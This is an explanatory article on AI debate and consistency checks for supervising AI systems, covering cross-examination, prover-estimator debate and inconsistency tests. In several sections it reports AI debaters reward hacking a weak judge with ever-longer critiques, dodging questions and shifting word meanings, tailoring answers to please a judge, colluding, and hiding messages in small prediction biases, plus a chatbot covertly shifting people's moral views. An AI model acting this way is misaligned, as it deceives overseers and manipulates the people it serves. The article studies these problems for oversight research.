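# Consistency checks on persuasive AI debaters in moral disputes

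## AI debate, persuasive debaters and the three kinds of contradiction

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, called debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. Developers can then train the debaters on those verdicts. The method is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems reliably when they are more capable than their supervisors.

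A debater earns its reward by convincing the judge, but a convincing answer can be wrong. One proposed safeguard is to search a debater's statements for contradictions and penalize it for them. This is most appealing in moral disputes, where the judge usually has no independent way to find out which side is right.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes go unchallenged.

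Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange even if they knew nothing about passports beforehand. It covers only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters are strong, each will have picked the line most damaging to the other. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate a single move can still watch two strong players finish a game and count the score.

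All of this depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with computer science, in which the judge is a simple algorithm H that can check only easy statements. In a two-move debate over a question q, Alice wins if she has some move x such that H(q, x, y) accepts her side for every reply y Bob could make. Each further round adds another "some move" and "every reply" to this condition. With enough rounds, perfect play settles any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

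One of their examples shows how debate can expose a false claim. Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. If her total is false, then at least one of the counts she gives for the lower and upper halves must also be false, or the halves will not add up to her total. Bob points to the false half, Alice has to split it again, and so on until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that one number. A moral dispute may contain the same sort of contradiction, but without a checkable fact to trace it to.

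The first experiment was a toy one in which two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that could not see the rest. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debate, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

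### Persuasive debaters and fallible judges

How hard it is to defend a lie depends on the judge as much as on the debaters. Judges who mistake length for quality, or who like to hear their opinions confirmed, give debaters a reason to argue at length or agree with them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described debate as an amplifier that helps judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, but strengthens the biases of judges below it. They offered the threshold as an intuition and asked for experiments.

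Training gives debaters many chances to find such weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on hard mathematics problems against a fixed, weaker AI judge. The same model wrote the solutions and criticized them. Debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer than training in which the judge saw only the solution, and it raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won nearly every debate. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help in the end, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict the players.

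Studies that only measure judges, without involving training, have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. One debater proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge ruled the solution correct or incorrect. Compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for its answer unopposed, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score is on a 100-point scale that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. Five pairings are too few to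 establish a rule, and the second condition is hard to meet in ethics, where there is no test case for checking an objection.

People seem to gain more from debate than most weak AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five set-ups and arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the scientific or technological topic. Those who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Those who questioned a single adviser barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among AI judges without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*,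 also found that people judged disputed COVID-19 claims more accurately after debate, improving from 63.2% to 70.1%.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how far style alone can move a verdict, using 68 debates based on four detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: padding, jargon, fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to whatever they hear first. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30% of judges could identify the side using the device, and those who could were less likely to vote for it (48% against 63%). The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one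 AI model, so the 8.6-point shift describes manipulations chosen because they seemed likely to work. People were also right more often when the true side spoke first (63% against 41%), but speaking order was fixed within each story, so this compares two of the stories with the other two.

### Why moral disputes are harder

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and could count the judge's errors. Nobody has a verified answer to a moral question, so researchers can't tell bad verdicts from good ones this way.

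In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates under these conditions on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They first recorded each of four models' answers, then let the model choose a side after reading a description of a judge likely to disagree with it. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but seldom switched without a description. The actual judge, an AI instructed to be objective, picked the same answer in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, regardless of who was arguing, so its prior opinions probably strongly influenced its decisions.

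Human moral opinions can also shift in a short conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults rated misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to push low ratings up and high ratings down. Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where it argued for leniency. Two weeks later, they were 4.7 and 6.8. Talking with a neutral chatbot changed ratings very little, though participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing. The sample is small, and the persuasive chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this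 drift as the explanation. If the result holds, the same technique can make moral judgments stricter or more lenient, so its success is not evidence that either change is correct.

Wording also affects moral judgments. People tend to favor inaction when a dilemma is described in terms of killing and action when it is described in terms of saving, according to the research behind *Moral judgment reloaded*, a validation study of moral dilemmas. The average effect of such framing on people is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation according to a meta-analysis cited in *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*. Four language models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) mostly kept their verdicts after surface edits to a story but often changed them when the point of view changed. A debater that learns which framing suits which judge could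 use it to influence verdicts.

### Contradictions that a judge can see

A judge who cannot tell which of two answers is right may still see that they cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. In one case, an AI system assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his or her criminal record. We can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether the defendant deserved bail. Irving and Askell give an example closer to ethics. We may not know whether an employer should call back a particular applicant, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the applicant's name.

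A consistency check is a set of related questions and a rule that any correct set of answers must satisfy. A violation is a set of answers that breaks the rule. If the rule is correct, a violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

A judge who sees only one debate often has nothing to compare it with. The models that sided with whichever judge they expected to face could have been consistent in front of each one. Finding the contradiction requires more questions. One method is cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot see one another's answers or the later debate.

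Some contradictions arise between related cases. Suppose two patients with equal chances of survival need the last ventilator in a hospital, and the debater argues for giving it to the younger. In another hospital, two patients of the same ages and with the same chances need the last dialysis machine, and the debater argues for giving it to the older. The debater can defend both verdicts by naming a relevant difference, a feature that justifies different moral verdicts on two otherwise similar cases. Perhaps the second hospital had already promised its machine to the older patient. If so, the verdicts are compatible, and it would be a mistake to count them as a contradiction.

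Other contradictions arise between rewordings of one question. A debater says yes, it is wrong to break a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger. Asked whether it is acceptable to help a stranger when that means breaking a promise to a friend, it says yes again. Both questions describe the same case, so the debater cannot justify its answers by pointing to a relevant difference between cases, although it might fairly reply that the two wordings do not mean quite the same thing. Changes of this kind are common. Carro and colleagues began their 2025 experiments with 300 questions and dropped more than half because at least one of the four models changed its stance when they paraphrased the question.

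A debater can also contradict its earlier commitments. For example, it might open by asserting that a volunteer's consent is always enough to make a risky medical trial permissible. When its opponent brings up prisoners who consented in return for early release, the debater answers that consent was never sufficient by itself. Debaters should give up a claim when they meet a good objection, but this one pretends it never made the claim. A judge can detect this with a commitment record, which lists the statements a debater is held to until it openly withdraws them.

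### Consistency, coherence, honesty and truth

A debater that passes every such test has shown only that its statements are consistent, meaning that they could all be correct together. To be coherent, the statements must also support one another, as a general principle supports the verdicts that follow from it. A list of unrelated moral opinions can be consistent but have hardly any coherence.

An honest debater says what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. It can fail a consistency check by reporting two beliefs that conflict, while a liar can pass by telling a consistent false story. In the 2025 debates, the models won more often when they defended the answer they had given beforehand, but a different AI model rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues call their measure of belief relatively weak. Even with a perfect measure,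 they could have used it only to judge whether a debater was honest, not whether it was right.

Truth concerns the answer itself. Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral answer true, or whether anything does. Irving and Askell's working substitute is the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and their biases pointed out. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. A debater that counts only the interests of its own nation's citizens in every case could be consistent, coherent and honest, but still wrong by that standard or almost any other.

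Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that if designers rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, the two could collude and "make statements that sound consistent but are both lies". Penalties for contradiction push a debater to make its answers agree. That pressure may favour the debater with the right answer, or merely the one whose values, right or wrong, are easiest to keep consistent.

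## Cross-examination: asking separate copies of a debater the same question

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) introduced cross-examination after simpler debate rules had failed. The team, then at OpenAI, had people stand in for future AI debaters. One honestly defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a clearly worse one. A typical puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters knew the puzzles thoroughly, but the judges found them confusing. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

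### Evasion in free-text debates

At first, the debaters took turns writing short statements in any form they liked. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer.

In theory, the honest debater can narrow the debate to the flawed step in the other side's argument, but the dishonest debaters avoided this by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them or asking new ones. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest side asked whether the answer would still hold if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest side stalled by asking what "varying" meant and added a question of its own. Some dishonest debaters also broke the puzzle down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

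The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other side's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the final round, which should concern one very narrow claim.

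These rules made it harder to change the subject but easier to exploit vague language. A narrow claim loses the context that made its meaning clear, and a debater can rarely define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters.

### The ambiguity exploit

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion Y. It argues that X is true, and that X implies Y. But X has two reasonable readings:

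- X1 is true but does not imply Y.
- X2 implies Y but is false.

If the opponent denies that X is true, the debater says it meant X1. If the opponent denies that X implies Y, the debater says it meant X2. Each answer is reasonable by itself, so a judge who sees only one has no reason to object.

This happened in the iceberg debates. One debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air inside it, or only the ice that remains. Water would spill over if the total displacement increased, but only the displacement of the remaining ice increases. The honest debater could explain this to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that the explanation did not work reliably within the character limit.

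The judge cannot rule against everyone who speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters do it too. If an ambiguous term had only two readings, the opponent could ask during the debate which one the debater meant. The exploit becomes serious when an argument contains more ambiguous terms than the debaters can clear up in the amount of text a judge can read.

### Questioning a copy

Cross-examination lets the opponent ask for a definition before revealing which part of the argument it will attack. The opponent picks an earlier statement and writes a question about it in up to 200 characters. The organizers then make a copy of the debater as it was just after writing that statement. The copy knows nothing about the later debate and answers in up to 200 characters. The opponent may repeat the question about ten times, choose one of the answers and quote it to the judge in place of an argument.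 The judge doesn't see the rest of the questioning, so it takes none of the judge's time.

Unlike a person, a language model can easily be copied. Developers can run the same model again with the later messages removed from its input.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10. The debater says there are five, but there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To reach five, the debater counts three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =.

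The copy might reply that the range starts just above 5 and includes 10. The two ranges then meet without overlapping, but the second contains only one prime, 7. The honest debater challenges the count, which the judge can check in seconds.

Or the copy might reply that the range includes 5. The range then does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5. The honest debater accepts both counts and objects that adding them counts 5 twice.

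If different copies give different definitions, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. If a copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and eventually show the judge the refusals. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

The same exploit is easy to construct in ethics. Suppose a debater argues that a city should ban a satirical play because the play harms religious believers, and cities should ban whatever harms people. If "harm" includes offense, the play may well harm believers, but a rule against everything offensive is hard to accept. If "harm" means only injury, the rule is more plausible, but the play injures nobody. Questioning a copy forces the debater to settle on one meaning.

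The two cases differ after that, because a judge can count primes. If the copy replies that harm includes offense, the debater can go on to argue that cities should indeed ban whatever offends people, and the judge has no similar way to check that claim. A commenter on the proposal raised a related problem. People arguing about whether viruses are alive can drop the question if they decide it is too vague, but people arguing about which of two actions is right still have to choose an action, even though they may also find the word "right" too vague.

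### A version for human debaters

People can't be copied, so the team needed a substitute to test cross-examination with them. One option relies on good faith. If a debater gives a different answer from the one their opponent expected, the two go back to the earlier round, fix the answer and replay the debate from there. A losing debater could abuse this by going back repeatedly.

The other option, which Barnes and colleagues had not tested when they described it, uses two teams of two, A with A\* and B with B\*. A\* and B\* leave the room while A and B debate. A and B can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If A suspects that B has adjusted a definition to suit the later debate, A challenges B. B\* then comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to the statement in question, and answers the same question. A\* reads the whole debate and both answers, then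 guesses which answer came from B\*. If the guess is correct, team A wins.

If B wrote down a clear meaning and kept to it, B\* should give much the same answer and A\* can only guess. If B shifted the meaning, the answers should differ in a predictable direction.

Commenters pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of persuading the judge should issue a challenge, even if it suspects nothing. One commenter proposed asking yes-or-no questions instead, with team A winning if B and B\* disagree. But A could then ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree about it. B and B\* could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing the question for one partner would defeat that plan, unless the partners could detect the reversal.

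These objections mostly concern the substitute for copying. The obscure question is also a problem for copying itself, because honest copies of an AI system could disagree about it.

### Why separate copies act as a commitment

A copy of the debater from the second round has no information about the opponent's attack on the word "between" in the fifth. Its answer can depend only on the question and on what had happened by the second round. For every question the opponent might ask, the answer, or at least the odds of each possible answer, is therefore already fixed, as if the debater had written out all its definitions in advance.

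The copies can still agree on a lie, since they are the same model and have seen the same messages. But they can't adapt the lie to each attack, so the honest debater can treat it as a fixed story and look for the flaw in it.

In theory, cross-examination greatly increases the range of problems that debate can settle. Ordinary debate can settle only problems in PSPACE, those solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, because everything the judge relies on has to fit into a fairly short transcript. A computer with enough memory for one transcript could work out who should win by trying every possible debate in turn.

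Cross-examination extends debate to problems in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). A yes-or-no problem belongs to NEXP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so a slightly larger problem can need a proof twice the length. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably much larger.

A map puzzle shows why separate copies help. The map has 2¹⁰⁰ countries, too many to draw, but a short program reports whether any two of them share a border. The question is whether three colors are enough to color the map so that no two neighbors match. A debater who answers "yes" cannot write out the coloring, but a copy can name the color of any one country. If the copies always give the same color for the same country, their answers define a complete coloring. If the true answer is "no", some pair of neighbors in that coloring must match.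 The opponent names the pair, a different copy gives the color of each country, and the judge sees that the colors are the same. If the copies give different colors for the same country, the opponent shows the judge that instead. A single debater who was asked about both neighbors together could make up two different colors.

Barnes and colleagues use a very long computation whose memory is too large for anyone to describe to the judge. A dishonest debater gives a false final result and a vague description of the halfway point. After another round or two, the descriptions of the start, midpoint and end of the disputed stretch are all vague, and the opponent can't tell which half contains the error. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any single digit of the memory at any step. The opponent can then find which half contains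 the error, and repeat this until one faulty step remains, which is small enough for the judge to read.

### Checking one disputed place

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) found a version of debate that works when the honest debater has only enough power to solve the problem in the normal way, even if the dishonest one has far more. They define cross-examination as letting each debater and the judge question copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with each other, and letting the judge read only selected parts of the debate.

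In the simplest procedure, debater A writes out every step of the reasoning behind its answer, and debater B names one step that it considers wrong. The human judge reads that step and the earlier ones it directly depends on, then rules for B if the step is wrong and for A if it is right. If A's answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by doing the work itself. If every step is right, B has no error to name. The judge rules on only one step however long the argument is, so a person could supervise the drafting of a very long contract by ruling on a single disputed passage.

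Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits the judge must read. They treat a calculation as a network of m gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. One debater states the output of every gate, and the other points to a mistake. The judge reads log₂ m bits to identify the disputed gate, one bit for its output and two for its inputs. For a network of about a billion gates, the total is 33 bits.

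A human judgment is less predictable than a gate, since two people may answer the same question differently. The 2023 procedure allows for this by having A predict how people would answer. In one example, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out those with clear flaws. Debater A predicts a 75% chance that a person would find a certain study flawed. If B disputes this, the judge puts the question to human raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings needed depends on how much small changes in individual judgments affect the final answer.

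We could use the same procedure for a moral argument, with human raters deciding whether a disputed step is acceptable. The result would be only as good as their ratings. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the same researchers' plainer explanation of their 2023 work, describes AI systems as performing computations whose individual steps people can judge. In a moral dispute, it is often uncertain whether people can do this. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where judges are wrong about some set of questions.

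Even accurate answers leave a debater some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes the version with human ratings. Because ratings vary, the judge must tolerate small errors in A's predictions. A can therefore shift every prediction slightly in one direction and still win about as often. Each shift reveals very little, but together they can convey a message unrelated to the question. For example, in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater could prove that it is while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

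Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent rounds as well as the error in a single round. In their model, an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a bias the check can detect wins less than 1% of the time. Detecting a bias half as large takes a run four times as long, and the judge does the extra work.

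### What the opponent must know

Cross-examination depends above all on the opponent knowing what the debater knows. The honest debater has to predict how copies of the dishonest one will define "harm" or "between", so that it can ask about the right word and attack the right claim, and it has to know where the resulting argument fails. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the two debaters copies of the same model. The honest debater then knows what the dishonest one would answer, or how often it would give each answer if its answers vary.

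A commenter doubted that copies would know this much about each other, since two identical people racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and not know what the other had worked out. Another commenter replied that the debaters could share both their training and their internal processing during the debate. That would make the assumption more plausible, but nobody in the discussion knew whether it would work.

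Even a debater that knows everything its opponent knows may not find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Barnes once played both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. As the honest debater, Barnes could not find the mistake, despite being fairly sure the argument was wrong because its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine. Cross-examination would have established what every term meant, but not which step was wrong.

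The method also assumes that an honest debater gives stable answers. Suppose it gives its usual answer 95% of the time and occasionally misreads the question. An opponent who can ask ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one unusual answer, and could show the judge only that one. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce the risk of a false alarm, in which a debater appears to contradict itself but its answers are actually compatible.

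Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that one of the debaters is completely honest, so that clear evidence of a lie decides the debate. They argue that this is enough to make honesty the best strategy, but worry that both debaters may be dishonest early in training. A judge who rewards only perfect honesty would then give neither a reason to become slightly more honest. One commenter was more optimistic, reasoning that the debater who lies more blatantly will usually be caught first.

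Training may also fail to converge. A dishonest debater does best if its own copies can predict its answers but its opponent can't. Since the opponent is also a copy of the same model, it can predict whatever the debater's copies can. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on one. They believe this game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two teams use, at least one team could do better by switching.

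### The dispute between Shah and bhauth

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended cross-examination in an online exchange with a critic who writes as bhauth. The critic asked why anyone who already had an honest strategy would need a debate, since they could use it to get the answer. Shah replied that nobody needs to have an honest strategy in advance, because the aim is to design a game in which answering honestly beats every other strategy. Penalizing debaters for inconsistency under cross-examination gives honest debaters an advantage, so training should push debaters toward honesty.

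In response, bhauth objected that developers would now be training for two goals: convincing the judge, and keeping the same position on the smaller arguments that support the main one. The second goal is poorly defined, because it is unclear whether every supporting argument counts equally, whether a debater can merge several into one to reduce the penalty, and whether changing an assumption that five of them depend on counts as one inconsistency or five. Good cases for and against a claim, bhauth also pointed out, should disagree on many intermediate points. If a model had to give the same supporting arguments on both sides, its two cases could differ only in their conclusions.

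Shah did not answer these questions directly, but pointed to earlier work on debate, including the proposal by Barnes and colleagues. Their rules avoid some of the difficulty. The judge doesn't add up inconsistencies, because the opponent quotes an answer as part of its argument and the judge decides the final round. The opponent questions a copy of the debater that keeps the debater's assigned role, so the two sides can still disagree. But developers would again have to decide how to weight inconsistencies if they deducted points for each one, which they might want to do in moral disputes where no single narrow claim decides the matter.

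The other main objection was that judges may be unable to understand the concepts a much more capable debater uses. According to bhauth, differences in ability between people already cause this problem. Shah did not expect so large a gap if the judge had unlimited time and the debaters could give unlimited explanations, which is far more than people get when they argue. Shah also wanted developers to increase capabilities gradually, using each generation of aligned systems to help supervise the next, so that the gap between debaters and judge stays small. This did not convince bhauth, who considered such debates useful for some purposes but not a solution to alignment.

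I think Shah is right that the penalty favors honest debaters over those that change their story.

Cross-examination does nothing against a debater whose copies all tell the same false story. An honest opponent then has an advantage only if it can find the flaw in the story and make the judge see it. Such a flaw always exists in a wrong answer to a physics puzzle, but a wrong answer to a moral question may depend on a value judgment that the judge cannot check.

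### Terms that change meaning between sub-claims

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) considered what developers would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. One weakness they identify is that a debater might define the same term differently in different sub-claims, so that an invalid argument looks valid. People who judge only the narrowest sub-claims may never see the two definitions together. Buhl and colleagues credit cross-examination with preventing this, but prover-estimator debate, the newer method on which they base their sketch, does not prevent it.

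Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed that method for arguments like the one about the water pipes, where both debaters may know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Their example is a very large number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors could be beyond any computer. A dishonest debater can claim the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains none. The opponent knows one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

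In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, divides its argument into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, earning a reward if it is right. The estimator doesn't have to find the false claim. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't reliably show that the estimator's doubts are mistaken, so it gains little from hiding the flaw.

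The method can reject good arguments. A prover can count on winning with a correct argument only if small doubts about the sub-claims add up to a small doubt about the conclusion, a condition called stability. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, there is still a majority even if a few turn out to be flawed. But if a moral argument depends on 20 premises all being true, and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 100%, if no two are ever false together. The estimator can defeat such an argument even when every premise is true.

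The July 2026 version of the method includes one element of cross-examination. In the last round, the prover has to answer without seeing the rest of the debate, so its answers at the lowest level must all come from one fixed proof. This restriction doesn't apply to the sub-claims above that level.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes another way to connect the levels of an argument, in which the debater loses at once if its answers to the sub-questions do not produce its answer to the main question. A wrong main answer must therefore come with at least one wrong sub-answer, which the opponent can try to pursue. If the opponent has at least a 1-in-4 chance of following the error at each level, it has at least a 1-in-64 chance of following it through three levels. Because this check compares the answers themselves, a debater might still pass it by changing what a word means from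 one level to the next.

Buhl and colleagues hope that future methods will combine prover-estimator debate with protection against shifting definitions. Their sketch covers only AI research and leaves out questions that involve value judgments.

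## Writing a consistency rule and measuring how badly it is broken

Cross-examination gives the judge answers from separate copies of one debater. The judge still has to decide whether those answers contradict one another, and how seriously. Researchers have mostly studied these problems outside ethics, using questions with numerical answers and rules that few people would dispute.

### Relations between questions and answers

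Fluri and colleagues write a consistency check as two relations. P is a relation between questions, and Q is a relation between answers. Whenever a set of questions satisfies P, the correct answers must satisfy Q. If f(x) is an AI system's answer to question x, the system is consistent on this check when, for every set of questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A person must be able to verify both relations, but doesn't need to know any of the correct answers.

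Suppose a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so the questions satisfy P. The forecasts violate Q, which requires the second probability to be at least as high as the first. At least one forecast must be wrong, whatever Argentina's real chances are.

In the simplest checks, P holds when two questions are equivalent, and Q requires the same answer to both. Other checks constrain the answers in only one direction. For example, a forecast of the men's 100-meter world record time can't be higher for a later year than for an earlier one.

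The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a method that software engineers have used since the 1990s. When they don't know what a program should output, they run it on several related inputs and check whether the outputs fit together. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025), which is about building tax software, compares this to the legal principle that courts should decide similar cases alike. It also warns that comparing cases in pairs can miss systematic errors. For example, the check would miss a program that overcharges every taxpayer by a tenth, because the program still treats similar taxpayers alike.

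A system can pass any number of consistency checks and still give wrong answers. Testers can try only some of the possible questions, and it is usually infeasible to prove that a large model never breaks a rule. Even a model that never broke a rule could be wrong every time, like the tax program.

Fluri and colleagues mainly chose rules that hold without exception. In software testing terms, they preferred soundness (every reported violation is a real error) to completeness (every error is found). Looser rules would catch more errors, but a person would have to separate them from false alarms.

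Automatic consistency tests can raise many false alarms. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of metamorphic testing, one research group collected 191 rules for language tasks, turned 36 of them into automatic tests and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), members of the group checked 967 of the violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. Some of the false alarms came from questions with more than one right answer. A model might describe David Bowie as the singer of "Space Oddity" in one answer and its author in another, and an automatic comparison could count this as a contradiction.

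### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues began with chess because programs play it far better than people. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Exchanging the positions of White and Black should make no difference either, after adjusting the ratings for the change of sides. The rating should also stay about the same after a player makes the only legal move or the move Leela recommends.

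The researchers tested rotations and mirrorings on 200,000 artificial positions and ran the other three checks on 400,000 positions from master-level games. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Exchanging the two sides changed it by more than 0.05 in 0.4%. In one severe failure, in a position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after Black played it. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

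Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such rare errors, so the researchers also tried adversarial search, which deliberately targets violations. They started with 1,000 random boards and selected those whose ratings changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. They then swapped pieces between these boards, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting again with new boards. After 50,000 boards, the ratings of 0.09% had changed by more than 0.75, compared with 0.01% under random sampling. The search found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling did because it selected for large ones.

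For forecasting, the team asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events whose outcomes nobody could yet check. They used 175 questions paired with their opposites, 104 questions with three rewordings each, 50 quantities forecast for five different years, and 51 sets of questions about two related events. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | What correct forecasts must satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
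|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | Every wording gets the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Totals never fall over time, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues asked the models identical questions four times and found that the slight variation in their answers explained less than a fifth of the strong rewording violations. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the simpler checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. They take this gap as a sign that more complicated checks could keep exposing errors as models improve.

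The legal experiments come closest to moral judgment. The team gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether to grant each one bail. They also made ten altered versions of each record, changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanor and a felony. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

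This rate is low compared with the forecasts, probably because each record had only a few features and the model could apply a simple rule to them. A simple rule can still be a bad one, since a system that refused bail to everybody would have passed this test perfectly.

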